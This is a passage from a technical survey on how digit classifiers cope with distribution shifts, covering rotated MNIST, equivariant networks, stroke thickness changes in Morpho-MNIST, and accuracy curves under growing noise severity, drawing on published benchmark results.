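Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran the best-known version of the third test. Their software, DomainBed, compares methods of domain generalization, which means training on several domains to do well on an unseen one. Earlier researchers had usually used the same 1,000 digits at all six angles, so the test digits also appeared in training at other angles. DomainBed removes this leak by dividing all the MNIST digits among the six angles. However, the scores at different angles then come from different handwritten digits, so they lack the pairing that makes other controlled shifts so precise.

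For each held-out angle, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of training settings, chose the best by accuracy on spare digits at the training angles, and repeated the whole procedure three times. Ordinary training (ERM) gave these results:

| Held-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 96.7% |

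Every held-out angle is 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, but only the middle angles have neighbours on both sides. People's handwriting slants by different amounts, so some digits in the 15-degree and 45-degree domains lean enough to look like typical digits at 30 degrees. When 0 degrees is held out, training covers only one side, and digits that lean the other way are further from the training data. Including the extreme angles in training should therefore help more than filling in the middle.

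*Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) found a similar fall at the extremes when digits were shifted up and down instead of rotated. A plain network trained on only some of the shifts scored 83% on unshifted digits, 45% to 51% at six pixels and less than 24% at eight pixels or more.

Some older results don't fit this explanation. The three earliest methods in DomainBed's survey, from 2015 to 2018, scored 93% or more at 30 and 60 degrees but only 78.6% to 85.2% at 45 degrees, about as low as at the ends of the range. Later methods scored at least 95.5% at 45 degrees. A quirk of the small shared dataset could explain the drop, but the published accuracies aren't enough to tell.

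### Why other training methods hardly differ

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested eight alternatives to ERM under the same conditions. Averaged over the six angles, all nine methods scored between 97.9% and 98.1%. These averages are close partly because the middle angles leave almost no room for improvement. Scores ranged from 95.6% to 96.6% at 0 degrees and from 95.5% to 96.9% at 75 degrees.

Rotation also gives ERM no misleading shortcut to learn. The digit's shape predicts the label at every angle, and the angle is unrelated to the label, so minimising average error already favours the right features. In DomainBed's Colored MNIST, by contrast, the link between colour and label changes between domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test domain, ERM averaged 58.5% accuracy on Colored MNIST, and invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support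 the same classifier in every domain, averaged 70.2%.

Many of the alternatives are also designed to make the network's internal features similar at all the training angles. Features that are similar from 15 to 75 degrees won't necessarily be similar at 0. Adding rotated copies of the digits would help directly, but DomainBed forbids this because the experimenters already know that rotation is what changes.

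The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also selected settings by leaving out each training angle in turn and averaging the scores on the omitted angles. ERM still averaged 98.0%. DANN, which trains the network so that a second network can't tell which domain an image came from, fell from 97.9% to 89.1%. Its score at 15 degrees was 78.1%, with a standard error of 16.5 points.

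Networks with equal accuracy can also differ in how well that accuracy holds up when the classifier changes slightly. In *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) took networks trained on four datasets, including rotated MNIST, and searched for small changes to the final classifier that would reduce accuracy much more on one domain than on another. In one case, a DANN network lost about 10 points on the held-out domain but only about 2 on a training domain. Networks trained with CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, withstood such changes better.

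### Building the symmetry into the network

A network can be designed to handle rotation instead of learning to do so from examples. An operation is *invariant* to rotation if turning the input leaves the output unchanged, and *equivariant* if turning the input changes the output in a predictable way. Ordinary convolution is equivariant to translation. A rotation-equivariant network is also equivariant to rotation by a fixed set of angles, usually multiples of 90 degrees.

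The first layer applies a filter that responds to an edge with ink below it and blank space above, along with three copies of that filter turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It records the four outputs in four slots. All four filters use the same weights, so the turned copies add nothing to learn. If the slots hold (1, 0, 0, 0) at some edge and the image turns anticlockwise by 90 degrees, the edge moves to a new place, where the same response appears in the next slot, giving (0, 1, 0, 0).

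Later layers rotate their filters in the same way and also shift the order of the slots, so they can detect combinations such as a horizontal edge meeting a vertical one at any of the four angles. At the end, the network takes the largest value across the four slots and averages over positions, which gives the same result for all four rotations. Taking the maximum after the first layer would discard the angles between strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

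Luu and colleagues propose a version for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses, and also tested conventional networks with and without the symmetry. The table gives accuracy averaged over all test angles for networks trained on upright digits and for networks trained on digits rotated by those same angles.

| Network | Four angles, trained upright | Four angles, trained on turned digits | Eight angles, trained upright | Eight angles, trained on turned digits |
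|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 43.17% | 96.32% | 41.02% | 95.74% |
| Equivariant CNN | 97.86% | 97.85% | 87.88% | 98.30% |

The equivariant network's symmetry is exact for 90-degree rotations, and training it on rotated digits gives no further benefit. With eight angles, its filters must also rotate by 45 degrees, which is only approximate on a square grid. The network loses accuracy as a result unless it also trains on rotated digits.

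Exact invariance is a drawback on digits because the network must give an upright 9 and an upside-down 9 the same answer, even though the upside-down 9 looks like a 6. The four-angle network scored 97.86% on upright digits and the ordinary CNN scored 99.20%, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. A network can avoid this problem by staying equivariant up to the final classifier and passing it all four slots, which preserves the orientation. On the Oxford Pets photographs, *Benefit of Structured Representations* reports 71.35% for a network of this kind, 63.78% for an invariant one and 56.13% for an ordinary one.

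A four-angle network is guaranteed to treat a digit and its quarter turns alike. That guarantee doesn't cover the tilts in a reasonable handwriting test, which stay within about 30 degrees.

### MNIST-rot in 2026

The symmetry is much more useful on MNIST-rot. Any angle is within 45 degrees of a quarter turn, so a four-angle network has to learn only a quarter of the circle from examples. *Group-Equivariant Poincaré Convolutional Networks* (Durrant, Baburajan and Leontidis, 2026) reports 95.11% accuracy for a network without built-in rotation and 98.17% for one with the four angles.

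When they extended the symmetry to include reflections, accuracy fell to 96.70%. A mirrored 2 can look like a 5, so treating mirror images alike discards information that a digit classifier needs. On CIFAR-10 photographs, where a mirrored car is still a car, adding reflections to a conventional four-angle network raised accuracy from 86.08% to 88.69%. Luu and colleagues found the same pattern. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.86% to 96.63%, though this was within the variation between runs, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose clearly, from 79.81% to 83.74%.

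Other design choices can matter almost as much as the symmetry. Singh and colleagues started with an equivariant network that scored 96.69% on MNIST-rot and changed only how it shrinks the image between layers. Blurring before shrinking gave 97.85%, and their own method, which responds consistently when the image shifts, gave 98.82%. These gains make sense if a small rotation moves each part of a digit much as a small shift would.

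### Rotation combined with colour

The Rotated-Colored MNIST experiment in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* only requires a model to classify digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Since 6 and 9 are in the same group, confusing them does not change the predicted group. The experimenters vary the angle in steps of 45 degrees, vary the link between colour and label, and flip 25% of the labels at random. The test domain has upright digits whose colour is unrelated to the label.

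The number of training domains varied from 3 to 17, with the total number of training images fixed. The paper's method, which aligns features only within selected groups of domains, peaked at 75.31% with nine domains and scored 73.45% with 17. The best version of CORAL, which aligns all domains, peaked at 71.96% and fell to 69.38%.

These scores look low because of the flipped labels. A classifier that identifies the true group in a fraction a of cases will match the recorded label in 0.25 + 0.5a of them, so even a perfect one should score about 75%. The peak of 75.31% is therefore effectively perfect, with the small excess due to chance. CORAL's 71.96% corresponds to identifying the true group in about 94% of cases, so the real gap between the methods is about twice the reported one.

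The experiment is weaker as a test of rotation because it excludes only one combination of angle and colour from training, so the training domains can include other upright digits with different colouring. The tables also compare the new method only with CORAL, at five strengths, and not with ERM, which had matched CORAL on DomainBed's rotated digits.

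## Thicker and thinner strokes

Thickening and thinning move the edges of a digit's strokes but leave the centre lines in place. Thickening can still fill a loop, and thinning can break a line, so either can change which digit a person reads.

### Maximum and minimum filters

The standard tools are dilation and erosion. Both compute a pixel's new value from a small neighbourhood around it, such as the 3 by 3 square with that pixel in the middle:

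- Dilation: x′ = the largest value of x in the neighbourhood.
- Erosion: x′ = the smallest value of x in the neighbourhood.

Dilation replaces each pixel with the brightest value in its neighborhood, and erosion replaces it with the darkest. MNIST digits are light on a dark background, so dilation thickens their strokes and erosion thins them. Inverting the images swaps these effects, so a program that thickens ordinary MNIST digits will thin inverted ones.

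The table shows one row of pixels across a small upright loop, such as the top of an 8. The loop has two strokes, each two pixels wide, with a two-pixel hole between them. White pixels have the value 1, and the rows above and below are the same.

| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| After 3 by 3 dilation | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| After 3 by 3 erosion | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

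Dilation adds one pixel to each side of a stroke, so a two-pixel stroke becomes four pixels wide. If the stroke surrounds a small hole, the pixels added on the inner sides can meet and close it. A 6, 8 or 9 can lose its loop this way, and a 5 with a narrow gap at the lower left can become a 6. Eroding the image afterwards doesn't reopen the hole, because every pixel around it is now white.

Erosion takes one pixel off each side of a stroke, so it erases strokes one or two pixels wide and thins a three-pixel stroke to a single pixel. It can also break a slightly uneven stroke. If an upright three-pixel stroke narrows to two pixels in one row, erosion leaves a gap three rows high, because the missing pixel also falls within the neighbourhoods of the centre pixels directly above and below. A gap at the top of a 9's loop makes it look similar to a 4.

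In *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition*, Bastien, Bengio and colleagues (2010) generated distorted characters for training, using up to ten sizes of filter for dilation but only the six smallest for erosion, "to avoid completely erasing thin characters".

The shape of the neighbourhood also affects how much a stroke's width changes. A 3 by 3 square adds two pixels to the width of an upright stroke but about 2.8 to a stroke at 45 degrees, because a square is wider from corner to corner. A circular neighbourhood adds nearly the same width at every angle.

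### The Morpho-MNIST pipeline

One pixel is a large step when a stroke is only two or three pixels wide. To make finer changes, Castro and colleagues process each digit in six steps:

1. Enlarge the image fourfold, to 112 by 112 pixels.
2. Binarise it: turn every pixel above half the image's brightness range white and the rest black. Setting the threshold separately for each image keeps faint digits from disappearing.
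3. For every pixel inside the digit, compute the distance to the nearest edge.
4. Find the skeleton, the thin line of points that are equally far from two or more edges.
5. Alter the enlarged digit.
6. Shrink it back to 28 by 28 pixels.

If they skip the fifth step, the result is almost indistinguishable from the original.

Castro and colleagues estimate thickness by averaging the distance to the edge over the whole skeleton and doubling it. This works because a point on the skeleton lies in the middle of the stroke, so its distance to the edge is half the local width. For example, a three-pixel stroke is 12 pixels wide after enlargement, so its skeleton lies 6 pixels from the edge and the estimate is 12 pixels, or 3 on the original scale.

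They then dilate or erode with a disc whose radius is proportional to this estimate. Dilation with radius r adds 2r to a stroke of thickness t, so doubling the thickness takes r = 0.5t. Erosion subtracts 2r, so reducing the thickness by 70% takes r = 0.35t. The published dataset uses these two changes, +100% and −70%. A fixed filter affects thin and thick handwriting very differently, as this table of stroke widths in pixels shows.

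| Original | 3 by 3 dilation | Scaled, +100% | 3 by 3 erosion | Scaled, −70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (+100%) | 4 | 0 (−100%) | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5 (+67%) | 6 | 1 (−67%) | 0.9 |
| 5 | 7 (+40%) | 10 | 3 (−40%) | 1.5 |

With a fixed filter, then, severity depends on the writer. The same setting erases one person's digits and barely changes another's.

Even with scaling, the −70% setting erases any part of a stroke narrower than 70% of the digit's average thickness, because the radius is based on that average. Strong thinning also dims the digit, since a line 0.6 pixels wide can't fill a pixel and appears at roughly 60% brightness after shrinking. Thickening makes the digit bigger, because dilation extends the ends of strokes as well as their sides. A digit 20 pixels tall with three-pixel strokes grows to about 23 pixels at +100%, although MNIST's creators fitted every digit into a 20-pixel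 box.

Later datasets deal with some of these problems. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) extends the Morpho-MNIST code to set an absolute stroke thickness and sets ink brightness separately, so one can change while the other stays fixed. *Learning to adapt class-specific features across domains for semantic segmentation* (2020) enlarges MNIST digits to 64 by 64 pixels, erodes them with a disc of radius 4 and then adds the original skeleton back, so that no stroke can vanish or break. The digit's average share of the image falls from 14.64% to 5.18%.

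### Thickness as a style of handwriting

MNIST already contains a wide range of stroke thicknesses. Castro and colleagues attribute this range to differences in pens and in how hard people pressed, and to the way MNIST's creators rescaled the scans. The creators shrank small digits less than large ones to fit the 20-pixel box, so small digits kept thicker strokes.

A thickness test differs from inversion, which gives every test image a background absent from the training data. Many thickened digits look as if they were written with a broad pen, and the training set already has some like that. The test therefore changes how common each style is and introduces new styles only at the extremes. Castro and colleagues found most of their altered digits so plausible that they recommend them as extra training data. They also left these digits out of their experiment on detecting abnormal digits,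 though another experiment tested the detection of unusually thick ones.

A convolutional network can still depend on thickness because its filters have a fixed size. For example, a filter five pixels wide, like those in LeNet-5's first layer, might have weights −1.5, 1, 1, 1, −1.5 across its width. Centred on a white three-pixel stroke, it outputs 3. On a one-pixel stroke it outputs 1, and in the middle of a stroke five or more pixels wide it outputs 0, because the negative weights fall on the stroke too. The network needs other filters, or later layers that combine edges, to recognise the same line at these other widths.

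There is a little evidence that stroke thickness matters for real handwriting. The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describe an MNIST-trained CNN that scored only about 90% on newly written digits, which were prepared in the same way as MNIST but had visibly thinner strokes. After a program adjusted the strokes to roughly MNIST's thickness, the network misread 2 of 60 digits, an accuracy of about 97%. An improvement would be expected if thin strokes caused many of the errors. But with only 60 digits, the 95% confidence interval for the 97% figure runs from about 89% to 99%, so the improvement is uncertain, as is more or less acknowledged in the notes.

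Thickness can also act as a misleading clue. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023), the training digits from 0 to 4 are thin and those from 5 to 9 are thick, while the test digits are thin or thick at random. A network can use this shortcut easily, since thickness is not hard to read from an image: a CNN that Castro and colleagues trained to estimate it had a typical error of 0.28 pixels. A low score on such a test would mostly show that the network had relied on the link between thickness and label. It would not show that thick or thin strokes are hard to recognise, which is what a test with the same change applied to all ten digits measures. (That dataset also ties colour to the label, which complicates its scores further.)

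### A test with swellings and fractures

Castro and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers on altered digits, but the alterations were local. A swelling magnifies a small area around a random point on a stroke. A fracture is a break across a stroke, and each fractured digit has three, each 1.5 pixels wide. They trained the classifiers only on plain digits. A third of the test digits were plain, and the rest had swellings or fractures.

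The overall drop in accuracy understates the effect of changing stroke thickness because a third of the images were left plain. The CNN's accuracy, for example, fell from 98.95% to 95.33%, a drop of 3.62 points. If only the other two-thirds of the images contributed to that drop, accuracy on them fell by about 5.4 points (3.62 ÷ (2/3)).

| Classifier | Plain test set | Mixed test set | Estimated drop on altered digits |
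|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 96.25% | 95.22% | 1.5 points |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 95.71% | 92.47% | 4.9 points |
| Fully connected network (MLP) | 97.97% | 93.15% | 7.2 points |
| CNN (LeNet-5) | 98.95% | 95.33% | 5.4 points |

The nearest-neighbour method gives a digit the most common label among the five most similar training images, giving closer images more weight. It did best on the altered digits, with about 94.7% accuracy against 93.5% for the CNN, though it was clearly worse on plain ones. Castro and colleagues suggest that a swelling or fracture changes few pixels and so hardly affects which training images are closest.

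If that is right, the ranking probably won't hold for changes in overall thickness. Doubling the width of every stroke changes about as many pixels as the original digit had inked, which should hurt a method that compares images pixel by pixel. The fractures are somewhat more relevant to thinning, since erosion can break strokes in a similar way. Castro and colleagues don't give accuracies for thickened or thinned digits, though they made both sets.

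### Accuracy on thick and thin characters

Few papers report accuracy on digits that differ from MNIST only in stroke thickness. The closest substitutes are one set of digits that combines thinning with other changes, and two sets of letters and characters.

| Images | Thickness changes in training? | Clean | Thickened | Thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, Cheng and Li (ERM) | No | 98.40% | 90.67% | 38.41%, with blur and lower contrast |
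| Handwritten letters, *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (baseline) | Yes | 95.63% | 95.28% | 94.84% |
| Tamil characters, *uTHCD-C* (nine networks) | No | 95.7% to 97.8% | Not tested | 93.6% to 97.0% |

The 38.41% may not be due to thin strokes, because the "thin" domain also includes blur and lower contrast. Cheng and Li don't state how strong the blur, the minimum filter or the contrast reduction is. If the blur and contrast settings match those of their separate blur and contrast domains, and the minimum filter is 3 by 3, a white stroke three pixels wide narrows to about 2.1 pixels, measured at half its peak brightness, while its contrast with the background falls to about 26% of the original. The domain would then reduce the strokes' contrast more than their width.

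The network had trained on blurred digits and on low-contrast digits and scored about 98% on each, so neither change alone is likely to explain the collapse, unless the "thin" domain uses much stronger settings. The more likely cause is the minimum filter or the combination of all three steps. The published score can't show which, but eight test sets, one for each combination of the three steps on or off, would separate them.

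*uTHCD-C* changes the stroke thickness of Tamil characters more cleanly. It reduces each character to its skeleton and then dilates the skeleton to a chosen width, so thinning can't erase or break a stroke, and the process doesn't blur the image or lower its contrast. Averaged over five severities, the nine networks lost between 0.8 and 2.3 points. One of them, MnasNet, scored 94.9% on thinned characters and 0.8% on characters with Gaussian noise. Training included small rotations, mirror images and colour changes, but no changes in thickness.

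These small losses may not hold for every network. All nine had first trained on ImageNet photographs, and they received the 64-pixel characters enlarged to 224 pixels, so even a one-pixel skeleton became a line about 3.5 pixels wide. The top two severity levels are also identical, and the mildest makes every stroke nine pixels wide, which thickens any that were narrower. Still, the gap between a loss of about 2 points and one of 60 suggests that thinness alone is not the main cause of the collapse on Cheng and Li's digits.

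The letter results are less informative about unseen shifts, because 11% of the training examples had thicker strokes and another 11% had thinner ones, made with the same 3 by 3 filters used in the test. Thinning was still the hardest of the ten alterations in that test. It lowered accuracy by 0.80 points, compared with 0.36 for thickening, which is consistent with a fixed filter erasing narrow strokes completely.

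In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) searched for images that a CNN would misclassify. Their program traced MNIST images of the digit 5 as smooth curves and repeatedly nudged the curves, keeping the images that came closest to fooling the CNN. It sorted the results by slant, breaks in the strokes and boldness, measured as the number of light pixels. Thin digits that leaned left and thin digits with broken strokes both had estimated failure rates above 80%. That figure doesn't apply to thin handwriting in general, because the program made new images from those already near failure. But the result suggests testing thickness together with slant and breaks, which a suite that changes one property at a time doesn't do.

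## How accuracy changes as a shift grows stronger

Both MNIST-C and Cheng and Li's suite use one setting for each transformation, which gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against severity. If two networks' curves cross, the network that does better at that setting does worse at some others.

### Two curves that cross

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured how accuracy on MNIST changes as Gaussian noise grows stronger. They trained small CNNs only on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, then added noise to the test digits in ten steps, raising the standard deviation by 0.08 each time. The table compares ordinary training (ERM) with CDANN, a variant of the domain generalization method DANN. For each method, it shows results for the networks that did best on clean digits.

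| Noise step | Standard deviation | ERM | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.37% | 97.70% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 98.65% | 96.93% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 97.25% | 96.60% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 82.72% | 88.87% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 48.36% | 64.78% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 21.98% | 36.37% |

The curves cross just above 0.16. ERM is nearly 2 points more accurate at 0.08, but CDANN is 16 points more accurate at 0.32, so a test at only one of these levels would show only one of the two rankings. Both gaps are larger than the spread between runs, although that spread is wide at step 4 (±9.9 points for ERM and ±5.1 for CDANN).

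Testing at a few more settings reduces this risk but can't remove it. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved this for adversarial perturbations in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. For any two lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one makes fewer errors at every size on the first list and the other makes fewer at every size on the second.

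That is a constructed case, but Risse and colleagues also found reversals in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, when an attacker could change each colour value by one level out of 255, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of 38%, against 43% for a network trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss. At eight levels, the rates were 92% and 73%. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one perturbation size. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) had already proposed plotting the error over all sizes.

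### How steep the fall is

Li and colleagues trained 20 networks with each method and also reported the three that did best at step 4. The ordinary CNNs, with about 370,000 weights each, were 77.8% accurate at step 4, 47.7% at step 5 and 26.5% at step 6. When they repeated the test with ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, the accuracies were 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8%. The larger network tolerates more noise, but its accuracy still drops by over 40 points between steps 4 and 6.

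Selecting the networks that scored best at step 4 overstates how well a network chosen in advance would do at that step. The ordinary CNNs with the best clean accuracy scored 48.4% at step 4, 29 points lower than the ordinary CNNs selected for their accuracy at that step. Li and colleagues fixed the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout, which left few settings to vary in ordinary training, so most of the 29-point gap probably comes from random differences between runs.

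Different networks can also fail at quite different noise levels. At a noise level of 0.3, Ford and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network scored 96.9%, which is close to the ResNet-50 result and far above that of the small CNN.

Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy collapses because the networks rely on local detail. They made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced two networks, one trained with ERM and the other with CAD, which, like DANN, discourages features from revealing the training domain. The ERM network responded more to small local features, and the CAD network more to the overall structure of the digit. Local features predict the label well until the noise obscures them, and then accuracy falls quickly. This is consistent with the arithmetic of filters, since noise disturbs small difference filters much more than broad averages. But the heat maps cover only a few digits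 and two networks, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it. Clipping also brightens the background, by about 0.13 at step 4 and 0.16 at step 5, and this may contribute to the fall too.

Training on more noise levels narrowed the differences between the best networks, but only slowly. The same kind of reversal appeared when Li and colleagues darkened CIFAR-10 photographs and made them grainier in steps. The networks that did best under mild changes were often significantly worse than others under strong ones.

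### The best training method depends on the network

| Training method | CNN: steps 4, 5, 6 | ResNet-50: steps 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8%, 47.7%, 26.5% | 97.4%, 84.0%, 54.8% |
| VREx | 90.1%, 74.3%, 53.4% | 64.6%, 32.1%, 17.4% |
| CAD | 94.1%, 78.7%, 58.6% | 78.8%, 50.6%, 30.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2%, 84.1%, 69.2% | 85.4%, 49.2%, 26.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7%, 57.7%, 35.7% | 97.8%, 92.4%, 76.5% |

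VREx, which penalises differences in error between the training domains, made the small CNN more robust to noise but not ResNet-50. With the small CNN, it beat ERM by 12 points at step 4 and by 27 at steps 5 and 6. With ResNet-50, it was 33 points behind ERM at step 4 and had the lowest accuracy of the nine methods that Li and colleagues listed. ERM rose from eighth place with the small CNN to second with ResNet-50.

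Network size may not be the only reason. Li and colleagues enlarged the digits to 224 by 224 pixels for ResNet-50 and trained it for up to 10,000 steps, twice the CNN's limit. They don't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of architecture.

The table also shows two methods switching order within one network, the CNN. At step 4, CAD led Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, by 0.9 points, but at step 5 Mixup led by more than 5 points. The 0.9-point lead is within the spread between runs, so the safe conclusion is that two methods that look equal at one noise level can be far apart at the next.

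### Training on strong shifts and testing on mild ones

Li and colleagues tested whether a network that has learned to handle a strong shift can also handle weaker ones without training on them, which would let researchers train on the strongest setting alone. They trained ordinary networks on clean digits plus one shifted domain and averaged the results over 20 runs.

Networks trained on strong Gaussian noise were generally more accurate on milder noise too. For rotation, tested in steps of 10 degrees up to 80, adding strongly rotated digits to the training data did not reliably improve accuracy at smaller angles. At the smallest angles, it could lower accuracy compared with training on upright digits alone. Domain generalization methods improved on ERM here, but only to a limited extent.

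Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a possible cause is that noise leaves the strokes where they are. A network that reads digits at a standard deviation of 0.8 has to combine evidence from many pixels, and the same combination still works at 0.16, where there is only about a fifth as much random variation. The background's brightness under mild noise also lies between its values in the two training domains.

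Rotation moves strokes through positions they occupy in neither training domain. At a turn of 40 degrees, ink ten pixels from the centre is 6.8 pixels from both its upright position and its position at 80 degrees. A network can learn upright and steeply turned digits as two separate sets of patterns without learning to recognise digits at the angles in between.

The loss at small angles may also have occurred simply because the network had fewer upright digits to train on. Li and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images among the domains, so a network trained on two domains saw half as many. Dividing the noisy data in the same way did not cause the same harm, but that does not rule out this explanation, because noisy digits are still upright.

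This account is incomplete, because impulse noise also leaves strokes in place, yet preliminary results with it did not follow the Gaussian pattern. They resembled the results for darkened photographs, where training on moderately strong shifts helped with milder ones, but training on the strongest shifts reduced accuracy on mild shifts and even on clean images. Each type of shift, and perhaps each training severity, therefore needs a separate test of whether training on strong shifts helps with mild ones.

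### Features learned from other images

A network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images might have smoother accuracy curves. Li and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a family of image models that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. They froze CLIP's weights, passed clean MNIST digits through it and trained a linear classifier on the resulting features. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from scratch on the clean digits.

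The ResNet-50 version of CLIP and the network trained from scratch did equally well on clean digits. At the first noise step, with a standard deviation of 0.08 (about 20 grey levels out of 255), CLIP fell more than 40 points behind. The gap grew until the noise was moderate. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, showed a similar but slightly milder pattern. Features from networks trained on ImageNet were also much more fragile than networks trained from scratch.

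On rotated digits, the features from both sources did slightly worse at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones. This test went up to 100 degrees, where some labels are doubtful, so the accuracies at the largest angles should be interpreted with caution.

Li and colleagues hypothesise that Gaussian noise is very rare in the images used to train CLIP and in ImageNet, while rotated objects are more common. They note that the rotation results fit this hypothesis, but they did not count noisy or rotated images in either collection, or train two versions of CLIP that differed only in how many such images they were trained on. The comparison also does not separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of freezing, because the network trained from scratch could adjust all its filters to digits and the frozen one could adjust none.

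The linear classifier on ImageNet features became significantly more robust when the training digits included the mildest noise. The features had not changed, so they must still have contained enough information to recognise noisy digits. The classifier trained on clean digits had relied too much on features that noise disrupts.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 recent models that handle both images and text on questions about altered images. It used 42 alterations at three severities and seven without severity levels. The models often withstood strong noise and compression, but some resampling and geometric distortions lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. The tests used neither MNIST nor a linear classifier on frozen features, so they don't establish why CLIP's features failed on noisy digits.

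### Rankings on larger images

Rankings also change with severity on more realistic images. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, with small trained add-ons that each strengthen one property, such as snow or a painting style, by a chosen amount. It tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such shifts at five strengths.

For painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low strength and worse at high strength. For cartoon style, the architectures ranked in the same order at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues treated two models as tied if their error bars of one standard error overlapped, a fairly lenient standard for calling a difference real. They also found that the ranking changed across seven severities of reduced contrast, a controlled shift that involves no image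 generator.

In the accuracies published by Dünkel and colleagues, two models change places as the shift grows stronger, which the average over all strengths does not show. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, scored 93% on unshifted images, against 87% for a large CLIP model. Both scored 85% at strength 2, and CLIP led by 82% to 79% at strength 2.5. ConvNeXt was still ahead on average, by 89% to 86%. This example may favour CLIP, since the researchers used CLIP's similarity scores, among others, to remove images that no longer showed the right object. The comparison on painting style did not include CLIP models.

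They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but many of the failures for cartoon style came at strength 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is an ImageNet class. Two shifts with the same average loss could therefore call for different precautions, since only a gradual decline gives some warning.

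The steps on the strength scale are only roughly even. In a user study, people clearly identified the intended shift in 24% of images at strength 1 and in 84% at strength 2.5. Digit tests have an advantage because a 20-degree rotation is twice as large as a 10-degree one, though not necessarily twice as hard.

### Reporting a curve, a worst case and an average

A plot of accuracy against shift strength should start at clean accuracy and show every severity tested, in units such as degrees or standard deviation on a stated pixel scale. It should also show the spread over several training runs. The researcher should choose the networks without looking at the shifted test images.

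The range of severities tested needs a justification. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. For digits, the corresponding limit is the point where the original label no longer fits the shifted image. Too narrow a range can also mislead. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured severity by how much visual information an alteration removes. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C covered only 43.6% of that scale and almost none of its milder half. One network scored higher than a close relative on ImageNet-C but lower when Shen and colleagues averaged over the full scale. Their measure doesn't work for geometric changes such as rotation.

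Average and worst-case accuracy both depend on the range of shift strengths, as the noise results for ERM and CDANN show. These figures come from the accuracies Li and colleagues published, including steps 6 to 10.

| Noise range | Average: ERM | Average: CDANN | Lowest: ERM | Lowest: CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.16 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| 0 to 0.40 | 74.7% | 80.2% | 22.0% | 36.4% |
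| 0 to 0.80 | 45.6% | 49.9% | 9.8% | 10.2% |

ERM does better on the narrowest range and CDANN on the other two. Over the full range, the lowest accuracies can't be used to compare the methods because both are guessing at that point, and these near-random scores also bring the averages closer together. An average should be reported with its range and weights. With evenly spaced severities, a plain mean gives each part of the range about equal weight, while uneven spacing favours the part with the most test points. If some severities are more common in use, they should count for more.

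The severity at which accuracy falls below a chosen level is also useful to report. ERM drops below 90% at a standard deviation of about 0.20 and CDANN at about 0.23, estimated by interpolating between the measured points.

For a suite with several shifts, Saxena and colleagues report the largest drop over all settings, the largest drop at low severity and the share of settings where accuracy falls by more than a tenth of its clean value. The low-severity figure is valuable because severity scales don't match across shifts. Mild glass blur lowered their models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while strong darkening lowered it by only 1.6. In *AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people in aerial photographs, two kinds of haze left images with nearly the same contrast, yet one detector found 39.1% of the people under one and 5.8% under the other. Each shift therefore needs its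 own curve of accuracy against severity.

A crossing also needs a statistical test before it is reported as a reversal. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) tested whether harder backgrounds changed the order in 206 pairs of classifiers where one had a reliable lead. In five pairs the measured order changed by more than 2 points, but none met the paper's standard for a real reversal. The corresponding test for a severity curve is whether each network has a reliable lead, over repeated training runs, on the side of the crossing where it scores higher.

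## Training on the shifts and testing defences against them

The obvious way to prepare a network for a shift is to train it on shifted images. Mu and Gilmer tested this in 2019 with the 31 corruptions they had considered for MNIST-C. They trained their simple CNN on clean digits until it stopped improving, then continued training copies of it on different mixtures. For each corruption in the test, they trained one copy on that corruption alone and another on the other 30. They also trained one copy on all 31. The table gives accuracy in percent.

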